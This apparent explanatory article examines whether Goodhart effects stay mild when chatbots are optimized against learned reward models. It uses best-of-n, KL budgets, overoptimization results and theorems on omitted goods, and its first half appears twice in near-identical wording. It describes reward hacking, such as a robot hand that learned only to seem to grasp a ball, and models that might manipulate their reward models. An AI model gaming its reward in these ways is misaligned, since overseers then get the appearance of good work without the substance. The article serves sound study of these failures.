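# Whether Goodhart effects are mild for rich proxies in practice

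## Proxies, Goodhart's law and the claim that the damage is small

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to a goal once people start optimising for it. The law originates in a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), Keith Hoskin later gave the law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The law matters in machine learning because engineers can rarely write down exactly what they want from a system, so they train it on a score that stands in for that goal.

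Neither wording specifies how much worse the measure becomes or how much pressure it takes. Some researchers expect this mechanism to ruin attempts to control powerful AI systems, while others expect it to remain a manageable nuisance. Both groups accept the law but disagree about these two quantities, especially when the score comes from a large body of human judgments rather than one crude statistic.

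### A chatbot trained on people's choices

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that gives helpful answers. Helpfulness is the *true goal*, meaning what the people who set the task want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Nobody can check every answer for helpfulness, so the company shows raters two answers to the same question and records which one they prefer. It then trains a second neural network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, r. In the usual set-up, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that raters prefer answer i to answer j is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))), so a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

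That number is the *proxy*, the score the company optimizes in place of the true goal. A *rich proxy* is one a model has learned from a lot of data about many aspects of the goal. A rule that scores longer answers higher would also be a proxy, but not a rich one.

The chatbot is the *policy*, meaning the model being optimized, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. There are two common ways to raise its scores. *Best-of-n* leaves the chatbot unchanged, draws n answers to a question and returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Reinforcement learning* changes the chatbot by repeating a cycle in which the chatbot answers, the reward model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure, from the raters' choices to the updates, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Best-of-n is the simpler method, but OpenAI's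 *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, taking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained with reinforcement learning.

The score can differ from the goal because the reward model mispredicts the raters or because the raters misjudge what helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, isolated the first error by using a large reward model in place of the raters. Its score, the *gold reward*, stands in for the true goal. The optimizer has no access to it, but the experimenters can plot it against the proxy. They acknowledge that their design excludes the second error, and mention as an example a robot hand that learned from human feedback only to appear to grasp a ball.

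Goodhart effects are different from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that an over-optimized chatbot really has become better at scoring well, and that the problem is what the score measures.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

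Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the failures by mechanism.

- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for whatever noise the score contains. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone: the tallest candidates will usually not be the best players.
- **Extremal.** Selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. If longer answers were always better in the raters' data, the reward model may go on scoring length highly well past the point where more text helps anyone.
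- **Causal.** Acting on the proxy leaves the goal where it was, because the two were only correlated through something else. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a chatbot that pads its answers adds length and no information.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy. In the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

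The two examples about answer length come from Gao and colleagues, who used the taxonomy to interpret their own results. Some of the four kinds are much more dangerous than others. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact measure. When the noise is well behaved, however, the higher-scoring answer is still more likely to be the better one. Gao and colleagues therefore reasoned that regressional error of this sort could not explain the declines in gold reward they observed, and they mostly blamed the extremal kind. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and warned that their results might not apply to models that can.

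### What "mild" could mean

Suppose the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the optimized chatbot's answers to the old ones 80% of the time. If raters actually prefer them 65% of the time, and that figure keeps rising with the score, the result is a *shortfall*, meaning the goal gains less than the proxy. If the figure reaches 65% and stays there while the score keeps rising, the result is a *plateau*. If it reaches 65% and then drops to 55%, the result is a *reversal*. *Overoptimization* is optimizing past the point where the true goal peaks.

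A shortfall, a plateau and a reversal call for different standards of mildness. In a shortfall, more optimization still helps, but less than predicted, so the damage is mild if the company knows to discount its predictions. A plateau wastes effort, and it matters more the earlier it starts. The severity of a reversal depends on where the peak lies, how steeply quality falls beyond it, and whether anyone can see the peak in time to stop there. A chatbot well past its peak can still be better than the one the company started with.

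Writers often don't separate the last two grades, a plateau and a decline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes true preference as eventually saturating or decreasing when the learned reward rises, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that performance can plateau or degrade. Whether an engineer should continue a training run depends mostly on which of the two happens.

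Majka and El-Mhamdi formalize the grading by asking what happens to the goal's expected value as the proxy threshold for selection rises without limit. In their "benign" case, the proxy and the goal become uncorrelated among the selected outputs, yet the goal still climbs to its maximum. In the "weak" case the goal stays bounded below its maximum, and in the "strong" case it falls to its minimum. The three cases correspond roughly to shortfall, plateau and an extreme reversal, although they are defined in the limit of endless selection, which no real optimizer reaches. The benign case shows that a vanishing correlation among top-scoring answers is weak evidence of damage, even though people often describe Goodhart's law as the correlation breaking down. The goal's average among those answers is a better measure of damage.

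### How much optimization

Saying where damage begins requires a measure of how much optimization has been applied. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the optimized policy π from the starting policy π₀, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y given by the optimized policy. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the optimized policy is just the starting policy restricted to some subset of the chatbot's answers, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's original probability. Ten nats is therefore as much selection as keeping only the top one in 22,000 answers.

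For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula. Rank all the answers that the chatbot might give by proxy score, and let u, between 0 and 1, be the position of an answer in that ranking. A single random draw has u spread evenly. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, and since the average of log u works out at −1/n, the result is

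KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With best-of-n, n = 4 gives 0.6 nats, n = 64 gives 3.2, n = 1,000 gives 5.9 and n = 60,000 gives 10.0. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats, so reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion answers per question.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence rather than its exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. At most, the policy always chooses the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, which is a reasonable assumption for paragraphs of text but not for yes-or-no questions.

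A more serious defect here is that the scale works badly for comparing methods, though it works well for comparing different amounts of one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. Best-of-n only picks among answers the starting policy would give anyway, while reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, and some of that change has nothing to do with the score. A chatbot that switches to British spelling, for example, has moved some distance in nats without becoming better or worse. A well-aimed change that is very small in nats can also alter behaviour a great deal. When Gao and colleagues measured optimization by the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. OpenAI reports that in the settings it had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached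 about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, but that figure can't be assumed to be safe for another method.

A recent experiment on a legal reasoning model illustrates how widely such figures can differ. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and the 45th training step while the proxy reward rose, and the logged divergence at the later step was about 0.007 nats. The sample is small and the divergence is approximate. Training software also often logs divergence per token rather than per answer, which would make the number look far smaller than those above. The decline is still hard to dismiss, because on a larger set of 320 questions the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly.

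### The worst case

The pessimistic argument starts from a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. If you estimate the value of many options without bias and choose the one with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than estimated, because an option is more likely to come top if its estimate happens to be too high. Worley (2019), in *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, combines this with Goodhart's law, so that a search for high proxy scores is partly a search for places where the proxy overestimates value. He concludes that most existing proposals for aligning AI with human values would fail in the limit of optimization pressure. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* likewise states that "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it."

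Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are poor and score 0, and nearly all the rest are good and score 1. A small fraction are worthless but have a quirk that makes the reward model score them at 2. The table shows how often best-of-n returns a good answer when one answer in a hundred has the quirk and when one in a million does.

| n | Quirk in 1 of 100 answers | Quirk in 1 of 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
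| 1 | 49% | 50% |
| 6 | 93% | 98% |
| 64 | 53% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 0% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 37% |

In the first column, the proxy looks excellent before optimization, with a 0.92 correlation with quality over the chatbot's ordinary answers. Optimization nearly doubles the share of good answers by n = 6, but almost all of that gain is gone by n = 64, and almost no answers are good by n = 1,000. In both columns, a maximizer that always found the highest-scoring answer would return a quirk every time. Stronger selection concentrates the output on the highest-scoring answers, and if those are errors, the quality of the output approaches the quality of the errors. The damage depends on how bad the worst high-scoring answers are, and the proxy's average accuracy doesn't limit it.

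I don't think the optimizer's curse is enough to support this argument. As defined, it shows only that the chosen option is worth less than its estimate. A reversal also requires that high-scoring, low-value outputs exist and that the search finds them. In a space as large as all possible texts, it is easy to believe that such outputs exist. Whether the search finds them depends on the particular optimizer, and a statement about the limit doesn't help answer that. The second column has the same fatal flaw as the first, yet best-of-1,000 does very well there.

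## Proxies, Goodhart's law and the claim that the damage is small

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to a goal once people start targeting it. The economist Charles Goodhart first made the point in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the law's familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The law matters in machine learning because engineers can rarely write down exactly what they want from a system, so they train it on a score that stands in for what they want.

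Neither wording specifies how large the loss is or how much pressure it takes to cause it. Some researchers expect this mechanism to ruin attempts to control powerful AI systems, while others expect it to remain a manageable nuisance. Both groups accept the law but disagree about those two quantities, especially when the score comes from a large body of human judgments rather than one crude statistic.

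### A chatbot trained on people's choices

Suppose a company wants a chatbot whose answers help the people who ask. Helpfulness is the *true goal* here, meaning what the people who set the task want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Nobody can check every answer for helpfulness, so the company shows raters two answers to the same question and records which one they prefer. It then trains a second neural network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer i a numerical score, r_i. In the usual set-up, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that raters prefer answer i to answer j is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))). A gap of 1 between the scores gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

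That number is the *proxy*, the score the company optimizes in place of the true goal. A *rich proxy* is one that a model has learned from a lot of data about many aspects of the goal. A rule that scores longer answers higher is also a proxy, but not a rich one.

The chatbot is the *policy*, meaning the model being optimized, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. There are two common ways to push it towards higher scores. *Best-of-n* leaves the chatbot unchanged, draws n answers to a question and returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Reinforcement learning* repeatedly has the chatbot answer, scores the answer with the reward model and updates the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure, from the raters' choices to the updates, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Although best-of-n is cruder, OpenAI's *Measuring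 Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, taking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained with reinforcement learning.

The score can differ from the goal because the reward model can mispredict the raters or because the raters can misjudge what helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, isolated the first problem by using a large reward model in place of the raters. Its score, the *gold reward*, stands in for the true goal. The optimizer has no access to the gold reward, but the experimenters can plot it against the proxy. They acknowledge that this design leaves out the raters' own misjudgments, and they mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

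Over-optimizing a proxy is different from overfitting, although the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert points out in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that an over-optimized chatbot really has become better at earning the score, and that the fault lies in what the score measures.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

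Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the failures by mechanism.

- In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for whatever noise the score contains. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone: the tallest candidates will usually not be the best players.
- In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. If longer answers were always better in the raters' data, the reward model may go on scoring length highly well past the point where more text helps anyone.
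- In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the proxy leaves the goal where it was, because the two were correlated only through something else. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a chatbot that pads its answers adds length and no information.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with goals of its own exploits the proxy. In the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

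The two examples about answer length come from Gao and colleagues, who used the taxonomy to interpret their own results. Some of the four kinds are much more dangerous than others. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but when the noise is well behaved, the higher-scoring answer can still be expected to be better. Gao and colleagues therefore reasoned that such noise could not explain the declines in gold reward they observed, which they attributed mostly to the extremal kind. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and warned that their results might not apply to models that can.

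### What "mild" could mean

Suppose the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the optimized chatbot's answers to the old ones 80% of the time, but the true figure is 65%. If the true figure keeps rising as the score rises, there is a *shortfall*, meaning that the goal gains less than the proxy. If it stays at 65% while the score keeps rising, there is a *plateau*. If it drops to 55% as the score keeps rising, there is a *reversal*. *Overoptimization* is optimizing past the point where the true goal peaks.

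Shortfalls, plateaus and reversals call for different standards of mildness. A shortfall makes the company's predictions too optimistic, but more optimization still helps, so the effect is mild if the company knows to discount its predictions. A plateau wastes effort, and how much that matters depends on how early it starts. The severity of a reversal depends on where the peak lies, how steeply quality falls beyond it, and whether anyone can detect the peak in time to stop there. A chatbot can be well past its peak and still be better than the one the company started with.

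Writers on the subject often don't distinguish a plateau from a reversal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that true preference eventually saturates or decreases as the learned reward rises, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that performance can plateau or degrade. An engineer deciding whether to continue a training run mainly needs to know which of the two will happen.

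Majka and El-Mhamdi formalize the grading by asking what happens to the expected value of the goal as the proxy threshold for selection rises without limit. In their "benign" case, the proxy and the goal become uncorrelated among the selected outputs, yet the goal still climbs to its maximum. In the "weak" case the goal stays bounded below its maximum, and in the "strong" case it falls to its minimum. These cases correspond roughly to shortfall, plateau and an extreme reversal, although they are defined in the limit of endless selection, which no real optimizer reaches. The benign case shows that the correlation can break down completely, which is how people often describe Goodhart's law, without any harm to the goal. A vanishing correlation among top-scoring answers is therefore weak evidence of damage, and the goal's average is a better test.

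### How much optimization

To say where damage begins, we need a measure of how much optimization has been applied. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the optimized policy π from the starting policy π₀, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from the optimized policy. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If we keep only the chatbot's answers that fall within some subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability under π₀. Ten nats is therefore as much selection as keeping only the top one in 22,000 answers.

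For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula. Rank all the answers that the chatbot might give by proxy score, and let u, between 0 and 1, be the position of an answer in that ranking. A single random draw has u spread evenly. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, and since the average of log u works out at −1/n, the result is

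KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n gives 0.6 nats at n = 4, 3.2 at n = 64, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats, so reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion answers per question.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However many samples one draws, the policy can at most choose the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, which is a reasonable assumption for paragraphs of text but not for yes-or-no questions.

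A more important defect here is that the scale works badly for comparing different methods, though it works well for comparing different amounts of one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. Best-of-n only picks among answers the starting policy would give anyway, while reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, and some of those changes can have nothing to do with the score. A chatbot that switches to British spelling has moved some distance in nats without becoming better or worse. A very small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal. When Gao and colleagues measured optimization by the proxy score itself, the two methods looked much more alike. OpenAI reports that in the settings it had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about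 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, but that figure should not be treated as a safe limit for other methods.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on a legal reasoning model, suggests how far apart such figures can be. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th training steps while the proxy reward rose, and the logged divergence at the later step was about 0.007 nats. The sample is small and the divergence is approximate. Training software also often logs divergence per token rather than per answer, which would make this figure look far smaller than those above. The decline is still hard to dismiss, because on a larger set of 320 questions the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly.

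### The worst case

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* states the pessimistic view: "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." The argument for this view starts from a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. If you estimate the value of many options without bias and choose the one with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than that estimate, because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. Worley (2019), in *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, combines this with Goodhart's law, arguing that a search for high proxy scores is partly a search for cases where the proxy overstates the true value. He concludes that most existing proposals for aligning AI with human values would probably fail as optimization pressure grows without limit.

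Suppose, for example, that half of a chatbot's answers are poor and score 0, and nearly all the rest are good and score 1. A small fraction are worthless but score 2 because of some quirk. The table shows how often best-of-n returns a good answer when the quirk affects one answer in a hundred and one in a million.

| n | Quirk in 1 of 100 answers | Quirk in 1 of 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 50% |
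| 6 | 93% | 98% |
| 64 | 53% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 0% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 37% |

With the common quirk, the proxy looks excellent before optimization, with a correlation of 0.92 with quality over the chatbot's ordinary answers. Optimization nearly doubles the share of good answers by n = 6, but almost all of that gain is gone by n = 64, and almost no answers are good by n = 1,000. A perfect maximizer, which would always find the highest-scoring possible answer, would return a quirk every time in both columns. Stronger selection concentrates the output on the highest scores, so if errors get those scores, the quality of the output approaches that of the errors. The damage therefore depends on how bad the worst high-scoring answers are, and the proxy's average accuracy doesn't limit it.

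The optimizer's curse does not fully support this argument. It proves that the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, which is a shortfall. A reversal also requires that high-scoring, low-value outputs exist and that the search finds them. It is easy to believe that they exist in a space as large as all possible texts. Whether the search finds them depends on the particular optimizer, and a statement about the limit can't settle that. A rare quirk does as much damage to a perfect maximizer as a common one, but best-of-1,000 does very well despite the rare quirk.

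### The skeptical claim

The skeptics claim that a higher proxy score brings a higher true value over the *explored range*, which is the set of outputs that an optimizer produces often enough to affect the result. Let U be the proxy, V the true goal and π_t the policy after an amount t of optimization, up to the largest amount T that people apply in practice. The testable claim is that whenever s < t ≤ T and the average of U is higher under π_t than under π_s, the average of V is higher too.

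This claim allows a shortfall of any size, but a plateau or reversal before T refutes it. A weaker version requires only that the policy at T be better than the one at the start. Best-of-64 with the common quirk meets the weaker version, at 53% against 49%, but not the stronger one. An experimenter with a gold reward can check both. Neither version applies beyond T, so the failure of a perfect maximizer is not an objection to either, and a long run of good results at T is not evidence about 2T.

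Whether a quirk turns up "often enough to affect the result" depends on how much harm it does. With the rare quirk, best-of-1,000 returns a worthless answer to about one question in a thousand. The company can accept that rate if the quirk is a garbled paragraph, but not if it is advice that could kill someone.

The claim that the damage is small assumes that the proxy is accurate on ordinary outputs, that practical optimizers stay near those outputs, and that proxies improve along with optimizers.

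Accuracy on ordinary outputs is the easiest of these to check, since the company can hold back some of the raters' choices and count how many the reward model predicts, but it is also the least sufficient. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small worked example in which RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. The common quirk described above has a similar effect.

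Optimizers therefore need to stay close to where they started. Best-of-n does so by construction. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), up to rescaling, where β is the strength of the penalty. An answer that starts out a million times rarer than its rivals has to outscore them by about 14β to become equally likely. This protects against the reward model's errors if they are *light-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are vanishingly rare. If they are *heavy-tailed*, with extreme errors common enough to dominate the top scores, gaps that large do occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that a higher score can then even go with a lower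 value among the top scorers.

The premise about improvement would keep the claim true as optimizers get stronger. Companies can collect new comparisons of the current chatbot's answers and retrain the reward model on them, so that its training data covers outputs that were once unusual. The returns seem to shrink, however. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but gains less with each round. Aouad and colleagues find that the divergence a reward model can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons it was trained on. By that rule, ten times the data supports about 2.3 more nats, and going from 6 nats to 10 takes about 55 times the data. Gao and colleagues found that divergence in an unpenalized reinforcement learning run grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so more comparisons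 alone will not keep up with an unrestrained optimizer.

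## The argument that the things people value are hard to pull apart

A proxy can omit something that people value, and more data about the things it includes will not fix that. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that a thorough enough optimizer pushes whatever the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. Skeptics accept the proof but reject its assumption that an optimizer can trade any valued thing for any other. They argue that in practice the things people value tend to rise and fall together.

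### What happens to the goods a proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world by L numbers, one for each good that a person values. They make these assumptions:

- The person's utility U rises whenever one good rises and the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with every good.
- Each good i has a floor b_i, below which it cannot fall.
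- The proxy rises with each of the J goods it counts, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest.
- The optimizer moves only through possible states and eventually gets the proxy as high as any possible state allows.

So if the process settles in a final state, every omitted good is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the optimizer could raise the proxy by lowering that good slightly and spending the freed resources on a counted good, and the state would not be final.

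Their illustration is a system that ranks posts or videos. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four goods, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. In the simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. If the lowest possible level of each good is zero, the system ends with 7.07 of each counted good and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each.

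Pushing an omitted good to its floor does little harm if the floor is high enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit as the floor is lowered. Under this condition, optimization ends below any given level of utility, however low, if the floor of an omitted good is low enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. (Formally, the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact set, for every level.) Steeply diminishing returns on every good are enough to meet this condition, given some technical assumptions.

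In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that this second theorem is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floors on what people value may not be low in reality. In Neth's example, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can go below zero, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20. Maximizing happiness alone yields 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. The theorem is too strong because its condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, even though proxies can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

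Neth replaces the condition with one called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted good is above its floor today and every possible state with that good at its floor is worse than today's state. Maximizing the proxy then ends in a worse state than doing nothing. The condition seems to describe many real situations reasonably well. But Neth stresses that the result concerns the long run and doesn't show how fast the damage arrives, so it doesn't refute the skeptical claim.

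### Four services and a budget

Suppose a town has 12 units of money and values four services: schools, clinics, parks and libraries. The value of each service is the square root of the money it receives, so every extra unit helps less than the one before. The best plan gives 3 units to each service, for a total value of 4√3, or 6.93. But the town manager's score counts only schools and clinics. A manager who can move money freely gives 6 units to each of those and nothing to parks or libraries, which reduces the total value to 2√6, or 4.90.

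The timing of the damage depends on where the town starts. Suppose it starts with 1 unit each for schools and clinics and 5 each for parks and libraries, for a value of 6.47. As the manager moves money to schools and clinics, value rises to a peak of 6.93 when every service has 3 units. It falls back to 6.47 when schools and clinics have 5 each, then to 4.90 when the uncounted services, parks and libraries, each lose their last unit. More than three quarters of the fall from the peak happens in that last step. A manager who stopped before that step would have left the town no worse off than at the start.

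Now suppose that spending on schools and clinics always helps the other two services as well. For example, a new school comes with a playing field and a reading room that are open to the public. The table shows what happens when the manager spends the whole budget on schools and clinics and a fixed share of it spills over to the other two.

| Share that spills over | Manager's score | Total value |
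|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 1% | 4.87 | 5.36 |
| 10% | 4.65 | 6.20 |
| 25% | 4.24 | 6.69 |
| 50% | 3.46 | 6.93 |

If a quarter of the money spills over to neglected services, the town gets 97% of the best possible value even though its manager ignores half of what it cares about. Even a 1% spillover recovers almost a quarter of the loss, because the first bit of money for a neglected service does the most good.

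The protection lasts only while the manager cannot buy the scored goods on their own. Units that go to parks don't add to the score, so a manager who discovers prefabricated schools without grounds or reading rooms can raise the score from 4.24 to 4.90 by buying them. Total value then falls from 6.69 back to 4.90. If only half the budget can go on prefabricated schools and clinics, total value falls to 6.31, so avoiding the coupling on part of the budget does limited harm.

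A richer proxy also reduces the damage, even without any spillover. If the score counts three of the four services and the manager spends freely, total value is 6.00. With 100 such services and a score that omits one, the town keeps 99.5% of the best value. These figures hold only if more of one service can make up for a lack of another. If the value is instead the product of the four amounts, a manager who spends freely and ignores libraries brings it to zero, however many other services the score counts.

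### Why goods might move together

In *Proxy misspecification and the capabilities vs. value learning race*, a post that the forum index *Goodhart's Law* dates to May 2022, Sam Marks made a general argument that the things people value are hard to separate. Agents choose actions, not states of the world, and there are far fewer independent ways to act than things to value, so one action affects many valued things at once. It is hard to raise one good without raising a related one, and harder still to raise two without raising a third. The more goods a proxy counts, the more capable an agent must be to raise them without also raising the goods the proxy omits.

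Simple algebra supports part of this. Suppose an agent has m independent controls and every good responds linearly to them. If the proxy counts m goods that respond in sufficiently different ways, their levels determine the settings of all the controls, and therefore the levels of every omitted good. The omitted goods can still end up low, because raising a counted good can lower an omitted one. For example, a video site that raises watch time by keeping people up late lowers their well-being. Marks's argument requires that raising the counted goods mostly raises the omitted ones, and his appeal to the number of possible actions doesn't establish that.

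One reader of the post objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed their conclusion by choosing a setting in which every good competes with every other. Neth points out that the theorem about floors requires only the proxy, not true utility, to rise with every good, so the result depends mostly on the assumption about costs. That assumption fails whenever an omitted good helps to produce a counted one. A factory owner who maximizes output alone will still feed the workers, because hungry workers produce less. The workers keep their meals only until the owner finds a cheaper way to produce as much, such as a machine that replaces them. The objection therefore limits where the theorem applies, but a more capable optimizer may make it apply again in situations the objection had excluded.

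### The margin of error and the race

Marks concluded that each level of capability has a margin of error. If the proxy's mistakes stay within it, an agent of that capability will do nearly as well by the true goal as if it had optimized that goal directly. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept a precise version of this. Suppose the proxy differs from the true value by at most ε in every state the agent can reach. Let x be the reachable state with the highest proxy score and y the reachable state with the highest true value. The true value of x is at least its proxy score minus ε. That score is at least the proxy score of y, which is at least the true value of y minus ε. The true value of x is therefore at most 2ε below that of y.

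A more capable agent can reach more states, so the proxy's largest error over those states either stays the same or grows. For a fixed proxy, the guarantee therefore gets weaker as capability grows. The actual damage doesn't have to grow, because an agent that used to exploit a flaw may find a higher-scoring solution that doesn't exploit it, but nobody can count on that.

Proxies learned from people do not stay fixed. Marks expected better learning systems to produce better models of what people want, and he described the future as a race between shrinking errors and shrinking margins. He didn't predict which side would win. The outcome depends on how narrow the margin is for human values, and on whether people can still tell good work from bad when the tasks get harder. Coding agents and the automatic checks that score them now offer direct evidence on the second question. Marks also suggested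 looking at consumer markets, which optimize for profit, customer ratings and professional reviews. If the air conditioners that do best on those measures are very different from the ones fully informed buyers would want, the margin is already narrow at the market's level of capability.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result that amounts to a small version of this race. In their model, a person observes the world at regular intervals and gives the optimizer a new proxy each time. They define the *sensitivity* of a good as (∂U/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i), roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The result assumes that the proxy counts the J goods with the highest sensitivity, valued as the person values them, and that the optimizer wastes nothing. True utility then rises with the proxy as long as the world stays close enough to its state when the person chose the proxy. Frequent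 updates keep the improvement going, provided that the optimizer can't leave this neighbourhood between updates.

In the town that starts with 1 unit each for schools and clinics, these services have the highest sensitivity, so the manager's score is the right one at first. If the council replaces the score when every service has 3 units, the town gets the full 6.93. If the council replaces it later, but before schools and clinics have more than 5 units each, the town is still no worse off than at the start. The speed of the optimizer therefore matters only relative to the speed of the correction.

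Neth objects that this remedy requires people to measure the sensitivity of every good, when they adopted a proxy because they couldn't measure the true goal. A less demanding rule is to stop the optimizer whenever things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy. People need only be able to tell which way the true goal is moving and to stop the optimizer. This rule doesn't guarantee reaching the best state, and a proxy that is wrong from the outset does some harm before anyone stops the optimizer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an optimizer that leaves every omitted good unchanged, so that gains in a suitable proxy are gains in utility. They acknowledge that it is difficult to protect a large and unknown set of goods.

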